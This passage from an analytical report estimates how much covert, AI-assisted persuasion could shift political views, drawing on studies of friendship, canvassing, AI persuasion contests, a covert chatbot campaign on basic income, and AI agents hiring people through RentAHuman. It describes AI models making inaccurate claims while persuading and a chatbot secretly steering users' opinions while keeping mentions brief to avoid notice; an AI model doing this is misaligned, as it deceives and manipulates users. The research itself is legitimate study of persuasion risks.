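That is half the average gap. The published version puts the reduction at 44%, or about 0.25 SD for each friend. But students may also have influenced group members they did not name as friends. Allowing for that, the draft gives a lower bound of 0.32 points, or about 0.09 SD each.

One reason to favour the lower end is that the draft's estimate of friendship's effect seems too large. By that estimate, friendship cut by 13 percentage points the chance that both students would move away from each other, but this happened in only 3.8% of all pairs. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the estimate makes sense only if the students who became friends would otherwise have been more than three times as likely as other pairs to move away from each other. It is more plausible that the groups also influenced students in ways other than through the friendships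 they named.

The direction of the effect matters more to an organiser than its size. Friendship mostly kept people from drifting apart. The effect was clear for pairs who started less than two points apart, but smaller and not statistically significant for pairs who started further apart. Algan and colleagues suggest that friends who agree about politics go on to take part in it together, while friends who disagree bond over something else. Among like-minded pairs, friendship raised the chance of joining the same political association by 25 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 5 points among other pairs. The direction of the shift also varied, with pairs of centrists tending to move to the right and most other kinds of pair converging towards the left. There was no evidence in the draft that friendship made people more extreme on average.

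These students were also unusually political. About 90% of Sciences Po students say they are interested in politics, so friends there probably discuss it more than most friends do. A smaller survey in June 2015 found effects of similar size but measured them much less precisely.

### A march attended together

Groups may matter more for political action. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, studied 849 students in Hong Kong, where a march for political rights took place every 1 July. In 2017 they offered randomly chosen students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd, which required going to the march. They made some of the other students a similar offer to count metro passengers a week later, so that payment alone could not explain any difference.

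The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no payment, the same students' attendance rate was still 5 percentage points above the comparison group's 2.5%. That difference is 0.32 standard deviations (SD), though any change in such a rare action looks large in SD.

The researchers had also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer. In 2017 this made no difference. In 2018 it made nearly all the difference:

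| Share of the student's group that received the offer | Effect on attendance a year later |
|---|---|
| About 1% | −3 points |
| 50% | +3 points |
| 75% | +8 points |

The negative figure may be due to chance. Students who received the offer along with many classmates were also more likely than those who received it almost alone to report new or stronger friendships with politically active people. These friendships may explain why they went back, but the students reported them after the 2018 march, so some may have begun there.

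Opinions changed much less. Soon after the first march, an index of support for democracy and related values was 0.13 SD higher among students who got the offer, and a year later it was 0.09 SD higher. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, said in an American Economic Association article that lasting commitment to a movement comes "through social groups". The experiment supports that for attendance, but it provides little evidence that the groups changed anyone's opinions.

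### Recruitment into an intensive group

The extreme case is a group that tries to become a person's whole social world. In the 1970s many people believed that the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, could brainwash almost anyone who attended its residential workshops. Guests spent days listening to lectures with friendly members and had little contact with anyone else.

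In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker tracked roughly 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

Even these figures exaggerate the group's power over an ordinary person. The guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with a religious movement, which most people would refuse to do. Barker later calculated that at most 1 in 1,000 of the people who visited one of the movement's centres in 1979 were members by the mid-1980s. Some of those who joined were probably looking for such a community and might have found another one. Members whom the life did not suit tended to leave, so the devotion of those who stayed is weak evidence of how the workshops would affect anyone else.

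Full-time membership is a much bigger change than a new opinion on housing or immigration, and guests who went home may have kept some sympathy for the movement. The share of people who change an opinion could therefore be higher than the share who joined in Barker's counts. Still, the counts show that constant attention from a friendly group fails to convert most people, even among those willing to try it.

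### What a supplied friend could achieve

| Relationship | Exposure | Shift in political views per person |
|---|---|---|
| Roommate with different politics (Strother) | About 7 months | At most about 0.15 SD |
| Member of the same induction group (Algan and colleagues) | 1 week, measured after 6 months | 0.05 SD |
| Friend made through the group (Algan and colleagues) | About 6 months | 0.09 to 0.25 SD |
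| Classmates offered payment at the same march (Bursztyn and colleagues) | 1 march, measured after a year | 0.09 SD, not significant |

For a relationship lasting several months, a reasonable central value of E is 0.10 SD, with a high value of 0.25 SD, or 10 to 12 percentage points near an even split. The low value is zero, because friendship had no reliable effect on students who started far apart. The central value is no higher than the average for deep canvassing, but unlike the roommates and students, the canvassers were trying to persuade people. A friend asked to persuade might have a larger effect, or might lose the friendship. None of these studies tested that, and none measured vote choice. No experiment has assigned people romantic partners, so the strongest version of Barnes's claim remains untested.

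These values apply only to friendships that form. At Sciences Po, a week together created a friendship that would not otherwise have formed in about one pair in six, so the effect of an introduction is much closer to 0.05 SD. An analyst who uses the larger figures should count only the introductions that become friendships in the delivery rate.

### How far influence spreads

The evidence on the spillover multiplier, M, is much better for turnout than for opinion.

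Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, sent canvassers to households with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a talk about recycling. Nickerson then compared turnout among those who had not come to the door. In both experiments, 60% of the effect passed to the other person. If every target lived with exactly one other voter, M would be 1.6.

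Later experiments suggest a lower figure. For *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (2017), Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues sent young Danes text messages encouraging them to vote. Other people were unlikely to see the messages. About 30% of the effect spread to others in the household, including parents.

Among roommates the effect is weaker and harder to isolate. PoliSciData's *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents* summarises a study in which Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez matched randomly assigned roommates at Florida State University to voting records. In 2016, 73% of students voted if their roommate did and 61% if their roommate did not. Much of that gap may come from living in the same kind of hall. Both or neither roommate voted in 63% of the 225 pairs, compared with 60% expected by chance among students of the same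 gender in similar rooms. In 2018 the difference was about 5 points.

If every person passed on a fraction r of a change, and those people passed on the same fraction in turn, the multiplier would be:

**M = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)**

An r of 0.6 would give an M of 2.5 if the effect kept spreading from person to person, but it seems not to spread beyond the household. Sinclair, McConnell and Green (2012) found that people affected turnout within their household but found no effect on neighbours. In Hong Kong, the students who got no offer were not noticeably more likely to march when many of their classmates did. So M should count only the first step, from the target to others in the household. Assuming that two-thirds of targets live with another voter, a 30% spillover gives an M of 1.2 for turnout.

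The multiplier for opinion, M, has to be estimated from indirect evidence, because none of these studies measured whether persuading one friend changed the other's opinion. The roommates in Strother's study moved at most about an eighth of the way towards each other, so a target whose view shifted by 0.10 SD would move a roommate by about 0.01 SD. If each target has one such companion, M is about 1.1.

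The published result from Sciences Po implies a larger effect, since each friend moved about 22% of the way towards the other. Counting two close friends gives 1 + 2 × 0.22 = 1.44, so 1.5 is a reasonable high value. The students had nearly nine friends each, but counting all of them at 22% would mean that students took almost 200% of their opinion from friends, when the maximum is 100%.

| Outcome | Low M | Central M | High M |
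|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Policy views | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The low values assume that nobody discovers the campaign and turns against its cause. The higher values for policy views also assume that the target's change of view lasts long enough to spread to others. These figures are based on roommates and friends who had six or seven months to influence each other.

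## What AI adds to a human encounter

The friends, roommates and canvassers in these studies had no help from AI. An organiser could use AI to find out what a target cares about, supply the persuader with arguments, or train the persuader beforehand. In text conversations, AI is now better than expert humans at changing minds. But most of its advantage seems to come from writing long, fact-filled replies almost instantly, and AI can give someone talking face to face only part of that advantage.

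### What the 2025 studies found

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which AI models talked to voters about the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted candidate preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. In the US election, the shift was about 2 or 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Because these points don't measure vote share, the result doesn't contradict the near-zero effect of canvassers before a general election.

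The models relied mostly on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of their claims were inaccurate, and Lin and colleagues found that the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more of these in all three countries.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies. The most persuasive was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved average agreement by 10.6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that imitated deep canvassing were less persuasive than those given only that basic instruction.

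The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all the models, about 81% of claims were accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims may get more of them wrong. False claims are a bigger problem for an organiser than for a chatbot, because a volunteer who repeats one to a neighbour may lose the neighbour's trust.

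### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The 2025 studies left open whether AI could be more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four pre-registered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

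The human experts had time to prepare and good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

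| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters and nearly twice as much as the canvassers. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The AI's lead was wider among people who initially favoured the proposal less, the people an organiser would most want to convert.

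The canvassers were at a disadvantage, though, because they normally talk to people in person and here they had to type. The platform also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or composing a reply while they waited.

### Why speed and length matter

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool meant to help them catch up with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to that AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching may therefore have had no effect, and any gain could have come from the extra practice.

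Limiting the AI's speed and length made much more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The volume of facts may explain this. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under human limits, compared with 37 without them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for less (75%), and participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

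However, the limits changed length, speed and the number of facts at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Facts also don't help every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models with either a plain instruction to persuade or the fact-heavy instruction from the 2025 study. In the second of its two experiments, the fact-heavy instruction raised the share of people Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

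Chen and colleagues also compared AI with real campaign advertisements. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, the models raised support by 20 points on average, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. This compares a conversation with a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so it doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a person in a conversation of the same length.

### When a person has to say the words

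Typing held the debaters to about 34 words a minute, and speech is much faster. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI about feminism averaged 10.4 minutes and 1,310 words, or about 126 words a minute. At that pace, two people talking for 14 minutes would say about 1,770 words between them. The AI in the contest wrote that many on its own in six replies, while a debater wrote about 320. A persuader who did half the talking would say about 880 words, half the AI's output and nearly three times a debater's.

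So people may be more persuasive aloud than the typing experiments suggest, which would reduce the AI's lead even without coaching. The rest would be hard to pass on, because a briefed volunteer has to remember the facts and fit them into a normal conversation. Listeners can't skim a long message the way readers can, and reciting statistics for seven minutes at dinner would seem strange.

AI can be persuasive in speech. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI speaking aloud persuaded people more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part and they could also read a transcript. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that human persuaders might have an advantage in person that doesn't show up in text, but they cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled, non-judgmental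 listening did not increase persuasion.

An organiser could also coach the persuader during the conversation, as Kokotajlo imagined, perhaps through an earpiece. The persuader would have to listen to the target and the AI at the same time. No published trial seems to have measured whether this changes more minds, and the debaters appear to be the only human persuaders tested before and after AI coaching. Civic Tech Guide's *canvasstraining.org* describes an existing app that lets canvassers practise aloud with a virtual voter and get feedback. Brigham Young University's project *artificial intelligence and improving democratic skills* is developing an AI that coaches people in real time to disagree productively about politics, and plans to test whether the skill carries over to conversations with others.

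### How little personal data adds

AI could also study the target in advance and suggest which arguments to use. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models each participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on the same material plus nine personal details, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of 5%, and no method added more than 1 point. An organiser using purchased data or social media would usually have less information about the target than the researchers gave these models.

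According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a smaller experiment with 900 people by Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81%, which seems a much bigger gain. But that figure compares an AI that had personal data with a human who had none, so it combines the benefit of the data with the benefit of using an AI. An 81% increase in the odds is also smaller than it sounds, because it raises one side's chance of winning from 50% to 64% if the two sides start with equal chances.

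Personal data may add so little partly because people reveal what matters to them as soon as they start to argue. Working America's canvassers simply asked voters which issue mattered most.

### Persuading people to act

In the fourth experiment of the 2026 contest, participants talked by text to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

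Facts about the issue may matter less when the goal is action. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a strategy that combined all the others. Encouraging people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21 points.

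That takes only a sentence or two, so a human persuader could do it as easily as an AI. Human speech may therefore be less of a limit on getting supporters to act than on converting opponents. But coaching may not add much here either, because all eight strategies worked, with fairly similar results.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an AI chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. A conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, depending on how they recruited people, and they assumed that one conversation in 20 would produce a lasting change. An advertisement cost 5 cents per view, and they assumed it would persuade one viewer in 2,000.

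The ranking depends on the researchers' assumption that an advertisement would have 1% of its survey effect in the real world, while the chatbot would keep 100%. They had asked 12 experts about the advertisement and used the lowest estimate. The median was 14%, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's.

An orchestrated encounter would probably cost more than either because it takes up a person's time. Suppose each conversation costs $20, including travel and waiting. If it shifts support by 4 to 5 percentage points, persuading one person costs $400 to $500, and more once the effect fades. If AI made the conversation 20% more effective, the initial cost would still be about $330 to $420.

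Real campaigns may also gain less from AI than experiments suggest. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every campaign has access to it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also says that AI probably does not yet outperform professionals outside the lab.

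### A multiplier for coached conversations

No experiment has measured how much AI planning and coaching improve a face-to-face conversation, so the multiplier here is a judgement. It applies to E, the effect per delivered encounter:

**E with AI = E × A**

The central value of A is 1.2. Coaching made the debaters about 12% more persuasive (a gain of 1.0 point from a base of 8.3), and personal data made AI models about 5% more persuasive. Multiplying the two effects gives 1.12 × 1.05, or about 1.18. As a rough check, the immediate effect of the AI deep canvasser tested by Costello and colleagues was about 1.2 times the average for human canvassers.

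The high value is 1.5. When the limited AI went from 12 claims to 37, its effect grew by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a coached canvasser who made half as many claims as the unrestricted AI would shift opinion by 12.9 − 2.6 = 10.3 points, or 1.5 times the canvassers' 6.9. This estimate is generous, because it requires the canvasser to make about 18 claims in one conversation.

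The low value for A is 1.0 because the gain from coaching was not distinguishable from zero. A could fall below 1 if coaching made people sound scripted.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from AI planning and coaching (A) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Effect of one deep-canvassing conversation (SD) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| The same effect in percentage points, near an even split | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7.5 |

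Untrained people have more room to improve. In the contest, the debaters were 1.8 times as persuasive as random members of the public, so an organiser who hired strangers online might gain a lot by training them. But the 0.10 SD baseline already comes from trained canvassers, so multiplying it by 1.8 would count the effect of training twice.

The multiplier should also apply only where someone is trying to persuade the target. If two dinner guests have no instructions, the AI has nobody to coach, and a silent scene on a railway platform has no arguments for it to improve, so A is 1.0 in both cases. For votes in a general election between candidates with party labels, the central estimate of E is zero whatever the value of A.

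## How often the encounter can be made to happen

Coaching a persuader makes no difference if the target turns down the invitation or talks about other things all evening. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one. The delivery rate, D, reflects that difficulty. It is about one in five for an open conversation on the doorstep, and probably lower when the organiser has to hide the purpose of the encounter.

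### A covert campaign in everyday conversations

The best evidence on the drawbacks of secrecy is the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues on universal basic income. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The covert campaign then began for 1,422 of the 3,160 people in the experiment. Their chatbot could argue its side when subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation came up, but only in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

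After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income, although the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They had chosen basic income because it relates to so many everyday topics, and they paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. After those five weeks, they added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

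The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, or about 2.2 times per person. If those mentions had been spread among people at random, only about 11% of the group would have had none (e^−2.2), but 40% had none, presumably because some people often talk to a chatbot about money and work and others hardly ever do. Most other political subjects would have been harder to bring up. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

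| | Eight weeks of covert mentions | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (17 to 25) |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

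Low delivery explains only part of the gap between the two effects. Some mentions contained no argument for the assigned side, and only 44% of the covert group ever got such an argument (about 51% of those who answered the final survey). The estimated effect on people who got one was 0.068 SD. If delivery had been the only problem, the covert effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. So secrecy cut the effect by about half because many people never got the argument. About four-fifths of the remaining effect was also lost, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation.

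That second loss should be counted in E, not D. An analyst who applies the deep-canvassing average of 0.10 SD to a dinner guest's passing remark could overestimate its effect about fivefold. More remarks may not increase the effect. When participants were split into thirds by how many openings their earlier conversations offered, the top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

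### Why secrecy limits delivery

An organiser could raise the subject more often, but people would be more likely to notice. Even with the cautious instruction, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They did not send measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks, though the weekly payment may have kept them using it.

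The open conversation was far more obviously an attempt at persuasion and still changed many minds. So recognising such an attempt does not stop it from working, at least among people paid to finish the conversation. Outside a study, people could walk away, so secrecy may help an organiser mainly by keeping the target in the conversation. But to keep the attempt secret, the organiser can say very little.

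It is unclear how far this applies to human persuaders, because nobody has run the same experiment with them. People often change the subject and share opinions over dinner, so a briefed guest could probably mention a housing scheme more easily than a chatbot can mention basic income while helping someone plan a trip. But human persuaders would have fewer chances. The chatbot had about 65 conversations with each person in eight weeks, while a weekly running partner would have eight.

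For a single dinner, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose two hours at the table cover as many topics as ten chatbot conversations, each with the same 3.4% chance of a mention. The chance that the subject comes up at least once is then:

**1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29**

The figure of ten is a guess. A guest who insisted on the subject could raise the chance to nearly 1, but the others at the table might wonder why.

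### How often canvassers get a conversation

Canvassers can say why they have come, so their main difficulty is finding people at home and willing to talk. In the 2018 immigration experiment by Kalla and Broockman, canvassers reached 2,374 of the 7,870 people on their lists, or 30%. About 70% of those they reached for the full deep-canvassing conversation completed it, so the delivery rate was about 21% (0.30 × 0.70). The people on the lists may have been more willing than their neighbours to talk to a stranger, because they had all already agreed to take a survey. Only 3.6% of the 217,600 voters invited by post had agreed.

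The appendix to Kalla and Broockman's review of campaign experiments gives contact rates for older American campaigns:

| Campaign | Share of targets contacted |
|---|---|
| Phone calls, presidential race, Wisconsin, 2008 | 14% |
| Canvassing, presidential race, Wisconsin, 2008 | 20% |
| Visits by the candidate, county commission primary | 31% |
| Up to four visits and two calls, ballot measures, 2008 | 57% |
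| Canvassing for a local transport tax, 2003 | 63% |

Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The transport campaign canvassed for a month and went out again in the final week. These rates are old, and people may answer the door or phone less often now.

Even when a conversation takes place, the voter may not remember it. In an election-day survey, only 38% of the 718 voters whom Working America had canvassed remembered any in-person contact from a campaign, compared with 24% of voters it had not canvassed.

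Canvassers make mistakes too. Working America's forms let canvassers record that they had read a voter the wrong script. In France, the Socialist canvassers kept to their randomised lists in only about a quarter of territories. An AI organiser could send better reminders, but it would still depend on people to follow them.

D also needs to count the same people that E averages over. In the 2018 experiment, the effect was 0.08 SD averaged over everyone who came to the door, including those who soon ended the conversation. It was 0.12 SD among people who stayed at least long enough to give their opinion on the policy, which implies that about two-thirds of those who came to the door stayed that long. So 0.08 SD goes with a delivery rate of 0.30, and 0.12 SD with a rate of about 0.20. Either way, the average effect across everyone on the list is 0.024 SD. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.30 would overstate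 it by half.

### What AI agents can arrange offline

AI agents can find and pay people to do things in the physical world, but there is little evidence that they can reliably bring two chosen people together. The best-documented gathering is still the 2025 event in San Francisco, which drew 23 people.

RentAHuman, the marketplace where agents can hire people, makes larger claims. In December 2026, its page *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, barely more than the company claimed within weeks of opening. The company offers to send someone to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or document an event, and the page includes a tool for planning where people should hold advertising signs. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company says it has handled jobs including organising a local event, and describes an AI-managed laundromat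 as an experiment. Neither page gives completion rates.

Independent counts show much less activity. On 20 February 2026, RentAHuman's homepage reported 12,049 "total bounties", but Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 active listings. The homepage counted every worker a listing asked for. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings found on 31 May, 980 from RentAHuman and one from its rival Human Pages. Of the 779 that were genuine task listings, 48.5% asked for some action in the physical world. Listings from accounts labelled as agents or bots were more likely than those from human accounts to involve physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). The audit covered only what requesters advertised, so it cannot show how much of the work anyone did.

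The listed tasks include some that an orchestrated encounter would need. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) found attendance at an in-person meeting among the listings, and Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* mentions going to events. Most jobs are short, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), so they suit a staged scene better than a year of weekly runs.

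Reports from RentAHuman's first weeks suggest that finding willing workers was easier than getting jobs done. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter earning nothing in two days of trying. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that 30 people applied for a $40 parcel pickup that nobody completed, though this is a secondhand account of a single task.

An organiser would also have trouble confirming that the encounter happened. In the May audit, 37% of the task listings asked for a photo. A photo can show that a worker reached the restaurant, but not that the target heard anything about the housing scheme, so an organiser who relied on photos would overestimate D.

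Apps such as Timeleft and 222 already use questionnaires to match strangers and send them to the same restaurant. But their customers want to meet strangers, so their turnout would be a poor guide to how the average voter would respond to an invitation.

### How people judge AI outreach

Targets who learn that an AI is involved may think less of the campaign, but there is little sign that they would refuse to take part. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

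Effects on seven-point scales were as follows:

| Outcome | AI instead of a person (US, UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02, −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant), −0.23 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.57 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.19, 0.27 | 0.87, 0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.56 |
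| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55, 0.48 | 0.38, 0.40 |

Willingness was already low, averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, so it had limited room to fall. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

A persuasive purpose seems to put people off more than the use of AI does. It lowers willingness by about 0.1 SD in both countries. If stated interest predicts behaviour, that would reduce a take-up rate of 20% to about 17%. The loss is small, but participants only imagined the contact, and they might react more strongly if they found out that someone had arranged a dinner to change their vote.

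Participants in the study were also told who would contact them and why, whereas the target of an orchestrated encounter would know neither. The results therefore apply mainly to campaigns that disclose the AI's role or are exposed. For those campaigns, the effect on later contact could matter more than the first refusal. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that AI outreach made people more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, much as the covert chatbot made users less willing to keep using it. If suspicion spreads, D should therefore fall for a campaign that depends on repeated meetings.

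### Setting the delivery rate

The value of D depends on whom the analyst counts as a target:

| Encounter | Who counts as a target | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation at the door | Everyone on the canvassers' list | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Covert mention at an arranged dinner | People who signed up to meet a stranger | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| New friendship | People who signed up to meet a stranger | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
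| Silent staged scene | Everyone who walks past | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values for canvassing are the share of targets that canvassers contact (assumed to be 20%, 30% or 60%) multiplied by the share of those contacted who complete the conversation (assumed to be 70%). The values for dinners are the share of Germany Talks registrants who had a conversation (44%) multiplied by the chance that the subject comes up (3.4%, 29% or 100%).

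For friendships, the central value is the same 44% multiplied by the one-in-six chance that a week together creates a friendship. The low value uses half that chance, because the Sciences Po students went on to share a campus, and the high value is based on everyone turning up. For friendship and contact encounters, D leaves out the chance that the subject comes up, because the experimental estimates of E are already averages that include people who never discussed it.

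If the targets are the general public, the values for dinners and friendships also need multiplying by the share of people who sign up. Few people accept cold invitations. About 0.09% of the voters whom Velez and colleagues emailed enrolled in their study, 0.9% of people who saw an advertisement for a chatbot had a conversation with it, and 3.6% of voters accepted a postal invitation to a survey. A reasonable working figure is 1%, though none of these invitations was to a dinner. At that rate, of 100,000 people invited, 1,000 would sign up, 440 would attend a dinner and about 130 would hear the subject mentioned. Canvassers with the same 100,000 names could expect about 20,000 full conversations.

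## How fast the effect fades

Some of the 20,000 people who finish a conversation with a canvasser will change their minds, and some of those will change back by polling day. The estimating formula accounts for this loss through persistence, P. The effect of a television advertisement mostly disappears within days, while a third or more of the effect of a conversation usually remains after a month. Few studies follow people for longer than two months, so an estimate for an election six months away depends heavily on how fast the analyst assumes the effect fades after that.

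### Advertisements fade in days

In January 2006, Rick Perry's re-election campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomise when its television advertisements began in 18 media markets and how often they ran. The researchers interviewed about 1,000 registered voters by phone every day and reported the results in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. The main advertisement showed sweeping landscapes while Perry talked about being proud of Texas, which gave viewers little to think over. Gerber and colleagues believe it worked by priming, briefly bringing favourable thoughts to mind without changing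 viewers' settled judgement of Perry.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the speed of decay more finely by matching about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements that had run in each person's area up to the day of the interview. Half of an advertisement's effect was gone in about four days, though 5% to 10% remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half was gone in one or two days and none seemed to last, but few of those campaigns had advertised early enough to provide a good test of lasting effects.

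Nobody randomised these advertisements, so other campaigning may explain some of the pattern. But the pattern also appears in county vote results from 2000. An advertisement shown the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one shown during the previous six weeks, so people apparently vote on opinions that would not have lasted another week.

### Conversations fade in weeks

Before their covert campaign on basic income, Velez and colleagues ran a shorter experiment with the same chatbot. They paid participants to discuss social media with it and randomly assigned it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD.

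If an effect loses the same proportion of its size every week, its decay is exponential, and its half-life, h, is the time it takes to halve. After a time t:

**P = 2^(−t/h)**

Rearranging this gives the half-life from any two measurements. Here it is:

**h = 3 weeks × ln 2 ÷ ln(0.168 ÷ 0.101) ≈ 4.1 weeks**

That figure is much less precise than it looks. The drop between the two surveys has a standard error of about half its size, so the data fit a half-life of just over a week almost as well as no decay. The experiment was also not pre-registered. However, other follow-ups to AI conversations give similar half-lives over the first month.

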